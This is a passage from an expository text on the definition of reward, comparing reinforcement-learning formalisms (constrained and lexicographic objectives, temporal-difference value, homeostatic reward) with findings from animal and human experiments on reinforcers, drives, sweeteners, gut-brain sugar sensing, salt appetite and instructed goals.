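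Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the axioms to living things. They argue that completeness fails for evolution, which keeps producing organisms that no single scale can rank. Grass and grasshoppers, for example, each survive in their own niche, and neither is the better solution. But the axiom concerns how one goal ranks outcomes, and a grasshopper might rank all of its own outcomes. Hamidi and Deacon accept the reward hypothesis on its own terms but argue that evolution has no goal of the kind the hypothesis describes.

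Their argument about independence is more of a threat, because it concerns individual animals. They concede that having many needs isn't itself a problem, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, as theories of homeostatic reward do. The difficulty comes from limits that an animal must not cross, as in their example of gathering food while keeping risk within a "survival budget".

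Suppose foraging brings a bird one meal at a 2% risk of death, hiding brings no food and no risk, and the budget is an average risk of 1%. Foraging with probability 0.5 ranks above always foraging because only the first plan is within the budget. If each plan is then mixed equally with hiding, always foraging becomes foraging with probability 0.5, which just meets the budget and yields half a meal on average. The other plan becomes foraging with probability 0.25, which yields a quarter of a meal on average. This reverses the ranking, which violates independence.

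*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, explains why subtracting a penalty for risk from the food doesn't work. If the penalty for a 1% risk is half a meal, foraging, hiding and every mixture of them score zero, so the bird has no reason to keep to the budget. With any smaller penalty it should always forage, and with any larger one it should always hide.

Bowling and colleagues answer that, under goals of this kind, what an agent should do now can oddly depend on what might have happened in histories that didn't occur. In the blog post's example, an agent can start on the left or on the right, and it can choose between staying and moving only if it starts on the left. An agent on the left faces the same situation whether it was certain to start there or had a 0.75 chance of doing so. But it should always stay in the first case, and stay with probability 2/3 in the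 second.

Animals also probably don't have budgets for average risk. Death happens within a single history, and an ordinary reward function can represent it as the loss of all later rewards. Described this way, the bird is weighing a meal against the risk of losing those rewards, which doesn't violate any axiom.

Some designers would reject any such trade, holding that no number of parcels could justify the slightest extra risk of killing somebody. Continuity then fails, because a gamble with any chance of a death, however small, is never as good as a safe but less productive run. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking meets the other three axioms, its utility can be a list of numbers compared in order, as in a dictionary, with each later number used only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends the result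 to agents that act step by step. The paper's "safety first" agent receives two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, and considers the second only when its options are equally safe.

This rule is so strict that a robot following it might never leave its charger if moving carried any risk. Such lists also still require independence, so they can't represent the survival budget. Even so, engineers can train agents for both kinds of goal. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for ordered objectives, constraints and risk, but an agent trained on ordered objectives or constraints learns from several signals and a rule for combining them, not from one number to be summed.

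## How animal research defines reward

Nobody writes a reward function for a rat, so researchers have to use its behaviour or its body to work out what rewards it. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. Over the next hour, the rat presses the lever more and more often. Most psychologists would agree that the rat got a reward, but for more than a century they have disagreed about which part of the episode was the reward. It could be the pellet, the state of having food, the act of eating, or the fall in hunger afterwards.

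### Satisfying states and reinforcers

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the *law of effect*: if satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the animal becomes more likely to respond in the same way when the situation recurs. Discomfort makes the response less likely. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour rather than feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to reach or keep. For a rat, having food is such a state.

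Satisfying states are often useful to the animal, but Thorndike stressed that they can also be harmful. People find overeating and drunkenness very satisfying, for example. He suggested that nerve cells strengthen whichever connections favour their own life processes, so learning helps the animal only when what is good for its nerve cells is also good for the animal. This explanation was speculative, but like the signal definition, it separated what drives learning from what is good for the animal.

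An outcome can also be useful without teaching the animal anything. Thorndike describes four boxes whose doors open 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat gets the same freedom and food in each case, but it would learn fastest with the shortest delay and almost certainly never learn with the longest.

B. F. Skinner defined a *reinforcer* as any stimulus that strengthens the behaviour it follows, leaving satisfaction out of the definition. Even when a rat is starving, a food pellet is a reinforcer for lever pressing only if the rat presses more often after getting it.

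Events with no obvious use can also be reinforcers. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, gives the example of turning off a light, which can strengthen lever pressing. He also mentions preliminary experiments by Wilse Webb, in which the click of an empty food dispenser reinforced behavior in animals that had never had a chance to associate the click with food.

### Is a reinforcer just whatever reinforces?

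Skinner's definition seems to make some explanations circular. We might say that the rat presses more often because the pellet is a reinforcer. But if we know that the pellet is a reinforcer only because the rat presses more often, we have explained nothing. In 1947 the psychologist Leo Postman warned that critics could reduce even Thorndike's account to "The animal does what it does because it does it".

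The psychologist Ernest Hilgard pointed out that Thorndike's definition lets researchers identify a reward without first seeing what the animal learns from it. They can watch whether an animal seeks or avoids food before training it, then predict what it will learn when food follows its behaviour. Skinner's definition provides no such test.

Paul Meehl defended Skinner's definition of reinforcement against the charge that it is circular. A definition is circular if it relies on the word it is meant to define. Skinner's relies on "stimulus", "response" and "strength", and researchers can measure the strength of a response without knowing anything about reinforcement. Meehl admitted that this doesn't remove all of the discomfort, because something always changes after an animal acts, if only the feeling in its muscles. If researchers could call any such change a reinforcer whenever behaviour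 grew stronger, no experiment could prove them wrong.

Meehl answers by imagining a Martian who knows nothing about hunger or pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat turns left and right about equally often at first, but later it nearly always turns right. A right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall and the North Pole, into a box with knots in the wood, and to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns. It then gives rats seeds for pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and they do these things more often too.

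The seeds are therefore a *trans-situational* reinforcer, one that strengthens any response the animal can learn. Meehl's *Weak Law of Effect* states that all reinforcers are trans-situational. His *Strong Law of Effect* adds that every learned increase in the strength of a response involves such a reinforcer.

Experiments could refute either law. The Weak Law would be false if an event strengthened one response but failed to strengthen another that the animal could learn. We can use the seeds to explain why the rat presses the lever more because we rely on what seeds did in the maze, just as a doctor can blame a patient's symptoms on a bacillus already known to cause them.

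Meehl allowed for some exceptions. For example, a very hungry cat probably couldn't learn to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food, because it would eat the liver first. Researchers could make the law empty again if they were free to invent such exceptions, so Meehl required that they be able to identify the competing response, which in this case is eating.

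Researchers still have to discover each reinforcer by experiment. Meehl thought it was unreasonable to want a definition that would identify them all in advance, since we can't learn what the world is like from a definition alone.

### Activities as rewards

The Weak Law turned out not to hold in general, which shows that it wasn't true by definition. Much of the evidence came from David Premack, who thought of the reward as an activity instead of an object. On this view, the pellet matters because it lets the rat eat. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he proposed that one activity reinforces another if and only if the animal does the first at a higher rate than the second when both are unrestricted.

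Premack tested this on a Cebus monkey, using a lever and a small hinged door. He first measured how often the monkey operated each one when it was the only one available. He then installed both and kept one locked until the monkey operated the other. The table gives the approximate average number of times the monkey operated each one per session.

| Arrangement | Lever presses | Door openings |
|---|---|---|
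| Only one of the two is available | 50 | 100 |
| Both are available and unlocked | 36 | 90 |
| Opening the door unlocks the lever | 22 | 80 |
| Pressing the lever unlocks the door | 120 | Low at first, then back to about 100 |

Access to the door more than doubled the monkey's lever pressing, but access to the lever did not increase its use of the door. The monkey could also push back a flap to reach an empty bin, which it did only about 20 times per session. According to Premack's rule, access to the lever should reinforce pushing the flap, even though it did not reinforce opening the door. We therefore can't say whether the lever is a reinforcer without saying what the monkey has to do to get it.

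One monkey is weak evidence, but *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991) describes later experiments that support the same conclusion. Premack found that running in a wheel could reinforce drinking in rats, or the reverse, depending on which the rat did more of at the time. He also gave 33 first-graders a pinball machine and a chocolate dispenser, and found that playing pinball could reinforce eating chocolate in children who preferred to play.

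William Timberlake and James Allison argued in 1974 that reinforcement depends on *response deprivation*, not on a preference for one activity. According to Appalachian State University's *Timberlake & Allison (1974) Response Deprivation Theory*, this deprivation occurs when an animal that does its usual amount of the required activity can't get its usual amount of the activity it earns. The animal then does more of the required activity to make up the shortfall.

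Suppose a child who is free to choose reads for 10 minutes and plays for 30 minutes every afternoon. Premack's rule and response deprivation make different predictions about what happens when a parent makes one activity depend on the other:

| Parent's rule | What the child's usual behaviour earns | Premack's prediction | Response deprivation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute of reading earns one minute of play | 10 minutes of play, down from 30 | More reading | More reading |
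| One minute of reading earns five minutes of play | 50 minutes of play, up from 30 | More reading | No increase in reading |
| Six minutes of play earn one minute of reading | 5 minutes of reading, down from 10 | No increase in play | More play |

The evidence favours response deprivation. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report an experiment in which rats ran more when the rule restricted their eating, and ate more when the rule restricted their running. The researchers didn't change how long the rats went without food between sessions, so hunger can't explain the reversal. Premack mostly exchanged the two activities one for one, which made it hard to notice that the rate of exchange mattered.

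If this is right, neither food nor eating is a reward in itself, because almost any activity can become a reward when a rule makes it scarce. This account is closer to the outcome definition than Skinner's account of reinforcers is. If we treat the animal's usual mix of activities as its goal, a reward is whatever moves the animal back towards that mix.

### Needs, clicks and money

Clark Hull, whose theory of motivation was dominant in the 1940s and 1950s, located reward inside the body. In his theory, a physiological need, such as a lack of food or water, creates a *drive*, such as hunger or thirst, that energises behaviour. Reducing the drive is the reward, so when a hungry rat eats, the reward is the fall in hunger.

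Hull's definition avoids circularity because a need exists whether or not the animal learns anything. But Meehl found it hard to use because nobody could say what all the reinforcing events in the nervous system had in common, and no psychologist would still equate even hunger with stomach contractions.

Animals also work for things that meet no obvious need. Barto's examples include hungry rats that sometimes preferred exploring to eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Some psychologists responded by adding drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched the idea of a drive too far, since an exploring animal often looks for more novelty instead of trying to end its urge to explore.

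Hull's followers had another explanation for rewards that don't reduce a drive directly. A *primary reinforcer*, such as food or water, strengthens behaviour without prior learning. A *secondary reinforcer* does so because the animal has learned that it predicts another reinforcer. Dog trainers use this when they press a clicker just before giving a biscuit. The click means nothing to the dog at first, but after enough repetitions the click alone can strengthen sitting. Money works similarly for people. It can buy food and many other things, so people still want it when they aren't hungry.

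Exploration doesn't seem to be a secondary reinforcer. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that exploring leads to food. A secondary reinforcer also loses its power if the primary one stops following it altogether, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal.

A secondary reinforcer resembles a rise in value. Suppose a dog learns in the same way as the parcel robot, and the trainer gives it a biscuit, which produces a reward signal of 1, after nine clicks out of ten. The dog estimates the value as 0.2 before a click and 0.9 after it. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error at the click is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, although the reward signal is zero. The biscuit produces an error of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so most of the learning happens at the click.

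The same calculation explains why clicks stop working if the trainer runs out of biscuits. The next click leads to an error of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the dog corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error each time, ten clicks without a biscuit reduce the value after a click to about 0.31.

The click is therefore a reward under the estimate version of the outcome definition, provided the dog's goal is to get biscuits. It isn't a reward under the signal definition, even though it strengthens behaviour. In this model, a click that the dog fully expected wouldn't raise value, so it wouldn't strengthen behaviour.

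The model doesn't show that a dog's brain stores a number for value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that the evidence for such numbers is weaker than researchers once thought. Some researchers prefer models that adjust the policy directly, but Fox and Loewenstein point out that these models still have to estimate how well an action turned out, including its later consequences. That estimate is a kind of value, even if the animal discards it after learning.

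### Liking, wanting and learning

Schultz deliberately defines rewards broadly, as objects or events that make us come back for more. A reward doesn't have to meet a need, so the definition covers a food pellet, a click once a dog has learned what it means, and a glass of wine that does the drinker no good. But people and animals come back for more for several reasons, and some can be present without others.

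The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes three components of reward. *Liking* is the pleasure of getting something, *wanting* is the motivation to get it, and *learning* is what the animal comes to associate with it or predict from it. The three usually occur together, as when a hungry rat eats, but a smoker can crave cigarettes while no longer enjoying them much.

An experiment that Barto describes separates wanting from learning. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten, they immediately ran more slowly. They hadn't yet had a chance to learn that food is less rewarding on a full stomach, so their motivation must have changed first.

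Berridge's theory of wanting uses a multiplier to explain how motivation changes with bodily state. As Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, the animal learns how rewarding something is in a standard bodily state, then multiplies that amount by a factor that depends on its current state. If an alley is worth 10 to a rat in the standard state, and the factor is 1.5 when the rat is hungry and 0.4 when it is full, its motivation drops from 15 to 4 as soon as it has eaten.

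The reward signal in reinforcement learning serves the same function as Berridge's learning component. Wanting is more like a value estimate that depends on the state of the body. Liking has no obvious counterpart, because a learning program can use a number as a score without enjoying it.

### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin returned to Hull's idea and made it exact. They represent the body as a set of variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a *set point*, its ideal level. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

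reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal has one variable, its energy level, with a set point of 10, and its drive is the squared distance from the set point. At level 4 the drive is (10 − 4)² = 36. Two units of food raise the level to 6, where the drive is 16, so the food is worth 20. The same two units are worth much less to an animal that needs them less:

| Energy level before eating | Drive before | Energy level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
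|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

The same pellet can therefore be a large reward, a small reward or a punishment. At level 10 it is a punishment because it pushes the body away from its set point. A bigger meal can also be less rewarding than a smaller one. At level 8, two units give a reward of 4, four give 0, and six give −12.

One need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows a formula that raises each distance to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With a single variable, this gives the squared distance again. Suppose an animal is 2 units short of water. If it isn't hungry, enough water to remove its thirst gives a reward of √16 = 4. If it is also 3 units short of food, the same water gives a reward of only √(81 + 16) − √81, or about 0.85, so the animal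 would do better to eat first.

The theory also deals with behaviour that Hull's couldn't explain, in which animals disturb their own balance in advance. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a signal preceded a daily injection of alcohol, the drop disappeared over eight days, because the rats had learned to warm up at the signal. On the ninth day they received the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to do the same, since a little heat beforehand prevents a much larger deviation later.

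This works because the agent maximises its discounted return. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its set points, with later deviations counted less. For any route that ends at the set point,

total reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total drive along the way

where γ is the discount factor and both totals are discounted. The starting drive is fixed, so when γ is below 1, the route with the most reward is always the one with the least total drive.

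Suppose an animal's ideal energy level is 10, and its reward for each change is the reduction in its squared distance from 10. From level 4, it could go to 7 and then to 10, or drop to 1 before reaching 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first path gives a total reward of (36 − 9) + 0.9 × (9 − 0) = 35.1, and the second gives (36 − 81) + 0.9 × (81 − 0) = 27.9. Without discounting, both totals would be 36, and the animal would have no reason to avoid nearly starving on the way. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

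The formula looks like potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the drive, but Keramati and Gutkin's reward doesn't discount the potential of the new state. Each step spent away from the set point therefore slightly reduces the total reward, so the total depends on the route.

The proof shows that an agent can keep its body stable just by pursuing reward signals, if the signals correctly measure the fall in drive. The same behaviour is then best under both the signal definition and the outcome definition, provided the goal is stability. But an animal can't wait for a meal to digest before learning from it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and smell. This estimate can be wrong. For example, a sweetener without calories produces a positive reward signal without reducing the drive.

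To explain why people keep eating very tasty food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin also assume a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 5, the two units of food at level 10 are worth −4 + 5 = 1, so the animal eats them. This fits the behaviour, but it means that reducing a need isn't the only source of reward in their model.

Some evidence supports the idea that rewards depend on the state of the body. According to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the theory can explain why the brain's dopamine response to salt depends on both the taste and the animal's need for salt. The proof is not evidence about how animals work, because it only shows what follows from the definition.

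Keramati and Gutkin also say their definition avoids the old circularity of saying that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. Researchers can measure whether the body is stable without looking at what the animal learns. This argument is convincing for body temperature but less so for body weight, which may have no set point and may just settle where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe the settling point mathematically as a set point. But if we find that point by seeing where the animal's weight settles, we can't use it to explain why the weight settled there.

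Even where a set point clearly exists, the theory takes it as given and attributes its origin to evolution, as Hamidi and Deacon note in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. The definition also applies only to rewards tied to something the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they don't yet know how to extend it to novelty or company, so it can't explain why a monkey would press a bar to look out of a window.

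## Experiments that separate the signal from the benefit

When a hungry rat eats, it gets a taste, relief from hunger and energy at nearly the same time. Experimenters can't tell from an ordinary meal which one changes the rat's behaviour, but they can find out by giving animals sweetness without energy, or energy without sweetness.

To apply the two definitions to these experiments, we have to specify the signal and the goal. Nobody can read the number that a rat's learning process receives, if there is one. The nearest equivalent is activity in its nervous system that strengthens what it has just done, so we treat that as the signal. Inferring the rat's goal from what it works for would be circular, so we fix the goal in advance as *benefit*, meaning whatever helps the animal stay alive and healthy. An experiment then supports a definition if the events that count as rewards under it are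 the ones that change behaviour.

### Sweet water, electric current and a view

Saccharin tastes sweet but gives the body no energy. In 1950 the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that it still worked as a reward for hungry rats, which preferred it to water and learned responses that produced it.

The hungry rats kept working for saccharin, and Sheffield and Roby concluded that the taste itself was a primary reinforcer. If sweetness were only a secondary reinforcer, which rats had learned to associate with energy from earlier meals, it should have lost its power when the energy stopped coming, as a dog trainer's click does when the biscuits stop. Others have doubted that saccharin is completely inert in the body. If they are right, the rats may have received some hidden benefit.

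Saccharin is a weaker reward than sugar. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone made animals prefer a drink and consume more of it. But taste without nutrition was a much poorer reinforcer, and only sucrose (ordinary sugar) made the animals respond more and more over time.

Animals also work for things to look at. In 1953 Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in an opaque box, where they learned to choose between two differently coloured doors just for a brief look at the laboratory outside. Two years later George Kish reported that mice touched a bar more often when touching it turned on a dim light.

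The monkeys got no food or comfort from the view, but they got information, and an animal that looks around will sometimes spot a predator or a meal. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, a bird with a strong reward for exploring ate far more worms than a bird rewarded only for eating. So Butler's and Kish's results show that an event can be rewarding without any immediate benefit, but they don't show that an interest in looking is useless.

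Electrical stimulation of the brain separates the signal from the benefit more cleanly. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves.

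The effect of electrical stimulation depended on where the electrode was. In an early survey of 76 points in rats' brains, the animals repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves at 36 points and avoided the current at 11. The current had no motivational effect at the other 29. General excitement therefore doesn't explain the lever pressing.

The current didn't feed the rats or give them any information about their surroundings, so it wasn't a reward under the outcome definition. It was a reward under the signal definition if it produced activity that normally follows something good. But the current may have mainly created an urge for more current, which would be wanting without much learning or liking.

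### Sugar that mice can't taste

In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues separated sugar's taste from its energy by using mice with a genetic change that left them unable to taste sweetness. They offered the mice plain water and water with sucrose. According to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*, the mice preferred the sugar water within about ten minutes.

The experimenters then replaced sucrose with sucralose, a sweetener without calories. According to another account in Scientific American, normal mice drank more sucralose than water, but the sweet-blind mice didn't. This rules out any remaining ability to taste sweetness in the sweet-blind mice. Sucrose also raised dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in the brains of the sweet-blind mice.

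*Tasteless Food Reward* (2008), a commentary published with the study, attributed the new preference solely to calories. If that is right, the experiment is good evidence for the outcome definition, because the mice's behaviour changed when they received a benefit without the usual signal.

But the benefit might have reached the brain by another route. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a test of one possible link, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. Sweet-blind mice found sucrose on one side of a box and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups with the neurons intact later chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time. Sweet-blind mice without the neurons chose it 50% of the time, which is chance. Only one of the two comparisons was clearly significant at the 5% level, so the result needs support from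 other experiments. If it is right, the energy in sugar doesn't change a mouse's preferences unless particular neurons respond to it.

### The signal from the gut

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced one such route from beginning to end. They gave nine normal mice a choice between the sugar glucose and an artificial sweetener, at concentrations the mice liked about equally. After 48 hours the mice drank almost nothing but glucose. Mice with impaired sweet taste, five of one kind and seven of another, made the same switch.

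The route starts in the intestine, where a protein that carries glucose into the body's cells also helps detect it. The vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, passes the signal to cells in the brainstem. When Tan and colleagues put glucose directly into the intestines of four mice, these cells responded strongly, and cutting the vagus nerve eliminated the response.

The researchers then blocked the output of the brainstem cells in six mice. These mice still preferred either sweet drink to water, so they could taste sweetness, but they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener. Presumably they still digested the glucose and used its energy.

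Tan and colleagues also switched on the pathway without sugar. They altered brainstem cells in eight mice so that a drug would activate those cells, then added the drug to whichever of two flavoured drinks the mice liked less. That drink's share of the total rose from 18% to 61%, although it was still less sweet than the other. In eight mice without the alteration, the share rose only from 19% to 21%.

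Two other substances separate the signal from the energy without any change to the brain. MDG is similar enough to glucose to activate the gut sensor, but the body can't use it as fuel. Fructose is a sugar the body can use as fuel, but it doesn't activate the sensor.

| What the mice drank | Energy from the drink? | Activity in the gut-to-brain pathway? | Did a preference develop? |
|---|---|---|---|
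| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fructose | Yes | No | No |
| Glucose, with the brainstem cells silenced | Yes | Blocked | No |
| A disliked flavour with the activating drug | No | Yes, from the drug | Yes |

In every row, the preference follows activity in the pathway rather than energy. MDG activates the gut's sugar-sensing pathway without supplying energy, much as saccharin tastes sweet without supplying energy.

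Tan and colleagues conclude that mice recognise the sugar molecule, not its calories. An earlier study, *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Mice formed much stronger preferences for flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose than for flavours paired with infusions of MDG. Surgery that routed food past the first part of the intestine made no difference. Glucose also raised dopamine when infused directly into the vein from the gut to the liver, while MDG did not.

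The two results are compatible, because MDG can be better than a sweetener and still worse than glucose. Mice apparently have at least one more sensor, which responds after the body has absorbed the sugar and only if the body can use it as fuel.

Fat has a similar effect. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice initially preferred a sweetener to a fatty drink, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They also switched to fat when the alternative was a sugar solution with the same calories, so calories alone don't explain the preference.

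A supporter of the signal definition can now say that de Araujo's mice never received a benefit without a signal, because they lost the signal from the tongue but still had others from further down. A critic might answer that this makes the definition impossible to refute, since its supporters can always suppose another hidden signal. Paul Meehl had the same worry about reinforcers, and it can be addressed in the same way, by identifying the signal independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Tan and colleagues did this when they found the pathway by its response to sugar, then blocked it and switched it on.

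The message in the vagus nerve is an observation, like the smell of a biscuit to a dog, and not the reward signal itself. The critic, which produces the reward signal, is somewhere further along the pathway.

Results in mice also may not apply to people. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* accepts that sweetness and calories can act as separate reinforcing signals in rodents, but finds that this doesn't establish how children choose their food.

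### Values that change before the next reward

The rats that slowed down in an alley as soon as they had eaten were in an experiment that Mollenauer published in 1971. In Barto's account, one other group trained hungry and another trained well fed, and the hungry rats consistently ran faster. That difference alone could mean that hungry rats learn to run faster, but the rats that switched from hungry to well fed rule this out because they slowed down immediately.

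The rats responded less once the food benefited them less, even though they had received no new reward signal. A supporter of the signal definition can easily explain this, because the rats had presumably eaten on a full stomach before and could already have learned how rewarding food is in that state.

Closing this gap requires a bodily state that the animal has never been in. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) used a lack of salt, which laboratory rats don't normally experience. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found it disgusting and learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing.

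After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the 12 rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt by the next day. They then presented the levers without delivering any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. Up to that point, they had found salt that strong disgusting every time they tasted it. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't just made them more active.

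Later that day the rats tasted the salt again and showed signs of liking it, but this didn't make the lever more attractive. When their sodium returned to normal, the lever partly regained its power to repel them, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the test day.

A learning program that stored a single value for the salt lever could not behave like this. That value would be negative after training, and the temporal-difference rule would have no new reward signal to correct it. Storing a separate value for each bodily state wouldn't help much, because the value for "short of salt" would still be at its starting point. If that was zero, the program would be indifferent to the lever.

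Nor does it help to multiply the learned value by a factor for hunger or need, as in the earlier example of a rat in an alley. If the lever is worth −2, any positive factor leaves it negative, and a factor above 1 makes it more repellent. Robinson and Berridge use a formula that adds the effect of the body's state instead:

motivational value of the cue = *r* + log κ + γ*V*(*s*′)

Here *r* is the learned value of what the cue predicts, κ represents the current state of the brain and body, and the last term is the discounted value of whatever comes next. When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Suppose *r* is −2 and the last term is 0. If the lack of salt raises κ to 20, its natural logarithm rises to about 3, and the value of the cue rises from −2 to about 1.

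The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. A single κ for the whole brain would make all three levers more attractive by the same amount, but only the salt lever changed. Something must connect the need for salt to the memory of a salty taste. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever called up this memory and that the rat's brain reevaluated the taste based on what the body needed at the time.

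If so, a rat resembles the heating controller that stores its own table of temperatures and rewards. The rat can look up how good an outcome would be without experiencing it. The entry for "strong salt when short of salt" must be mostly inherited, because the rat could not have learned it from experience.

The rats approached the lever, as their needs predicted, even though past reward signals predicted that they would avoid it. The outcome definition therefore better predicts what the rats pursued. But the lever's appearance didn't help them get salt, since Robinson and Berridge delivered none in that part of the test. Its appearance counts as a reward only under the estimate version, and only if the rats expected salt to follow. The need also had to reach the brain in some form, and one of the injected drugs imitates a hormone that signals a lack of sodium.

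Some earlier experiments had seemed to show the opposite. Rats that needed salt for the first time didn't pursue actions that had previously produced it until they had tasted salt while they needed it. In other experiments, salt-deprived rats pressed more on a lever that had been paired with salt. Robinson and Berridge think a distinctive cue explains the difference, because it can become attractive immediately, while a decision based on remembered outcomes has to wait for new experience. The main test used 12 rats, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

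Researchers study a similar ability in people by making an outcome less desirable after training and checking whether participants stop working for it. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, scanned 59 people during such a task. Part of the prefrontal cortex represented the outcome before it arrived, and people with stronger representations adjusted their behaviour more. Stein and colleagues call this preliminary.

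### Goals set by instruction

People can start treating something as a reward because somebody tells them to. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle and colleagues (2022) used abstract images that participants had never seen. Once an image stood for success, participants could learn from it as they would from points, and it produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

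Two later experiments repeated the behavioural result. In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, Molinaro and Collins asked people to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, a correct answer produced a fractal image that the experimenters had just labelled "Goal", and a wrong answer produced one labelled "Nongoal".

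| Goal images | Participants | Correct answers with points | Correct answers with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| The same two images throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so people learned from the images, but they learned less well than from points. Memory explains part of the gap, since it shrank when the images stayed the same. Some gap remained with fixed images, even though people recognised success as accurately as they did with points and both kinds of feedback carried the same information. Points may have provided a stronger signal, because participants said that points felt more rewarding.

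Molinaro and Collins also point out that in the original brain scans, the response to goal images didn't reach statistical significance in one part of the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. This doesn't show that the response was absent, and a comparison across the whole brain found no difference between goal images and points.

New goals seem to impair learning less when a person can describe them simply. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) first varied the number of goal images in a block from one to four. Their 54 participants learned less well as the number rose, even though they had to remember only one pair of images at a time. A second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goal images fixed and varied the rule that identified them. Under some rules one feature was enough, for example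 if every filled shape was a goal. Under others, people had to combine shape, colour and filling. They learned the keys better when the rule was simple.

Molinaro and Collins infer that people first hold a new goal in working memory, then compress it into a short rule that takes little effort to apply and in effect serves as their reward function. Molinaro and Collins regard outcomes that meet such a goal as a third class of reward, alongside primary and secondary ones, because the images had never come with food, money or points. That claim may be too strong, since some of the value may come from the word "goal" and the experience of following instructions, both of which people have long associated with approval and success.

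The images didn't improve anyone's health, so health benefits can't explain why they worked. If we define benefit by the participants' own goals instead, the outcome definition fits, since they were trying to produce correct answers. The signal definition also fits, and it more easily explains why equally informative feedback taught people less when it felt less rewarding.

Instructions also affect how people choose. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) noticed that choice experiments nearly always ask for the best option, so the most rewarding item is also the one that fits the task. They separated the two by asking people to pick the worst item in half of the trials. Each of their two main studies had 30 participants, who rated consumer goods and then chose from sets of four.

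People chose faster from sets of goods they liked when they had to pick the best item, and faster from sets they disliked when they had to pick the worst. The two effects were about the same size, and liking had no separate effect on speed. A follow-up in which people received one of the products gave the same result.

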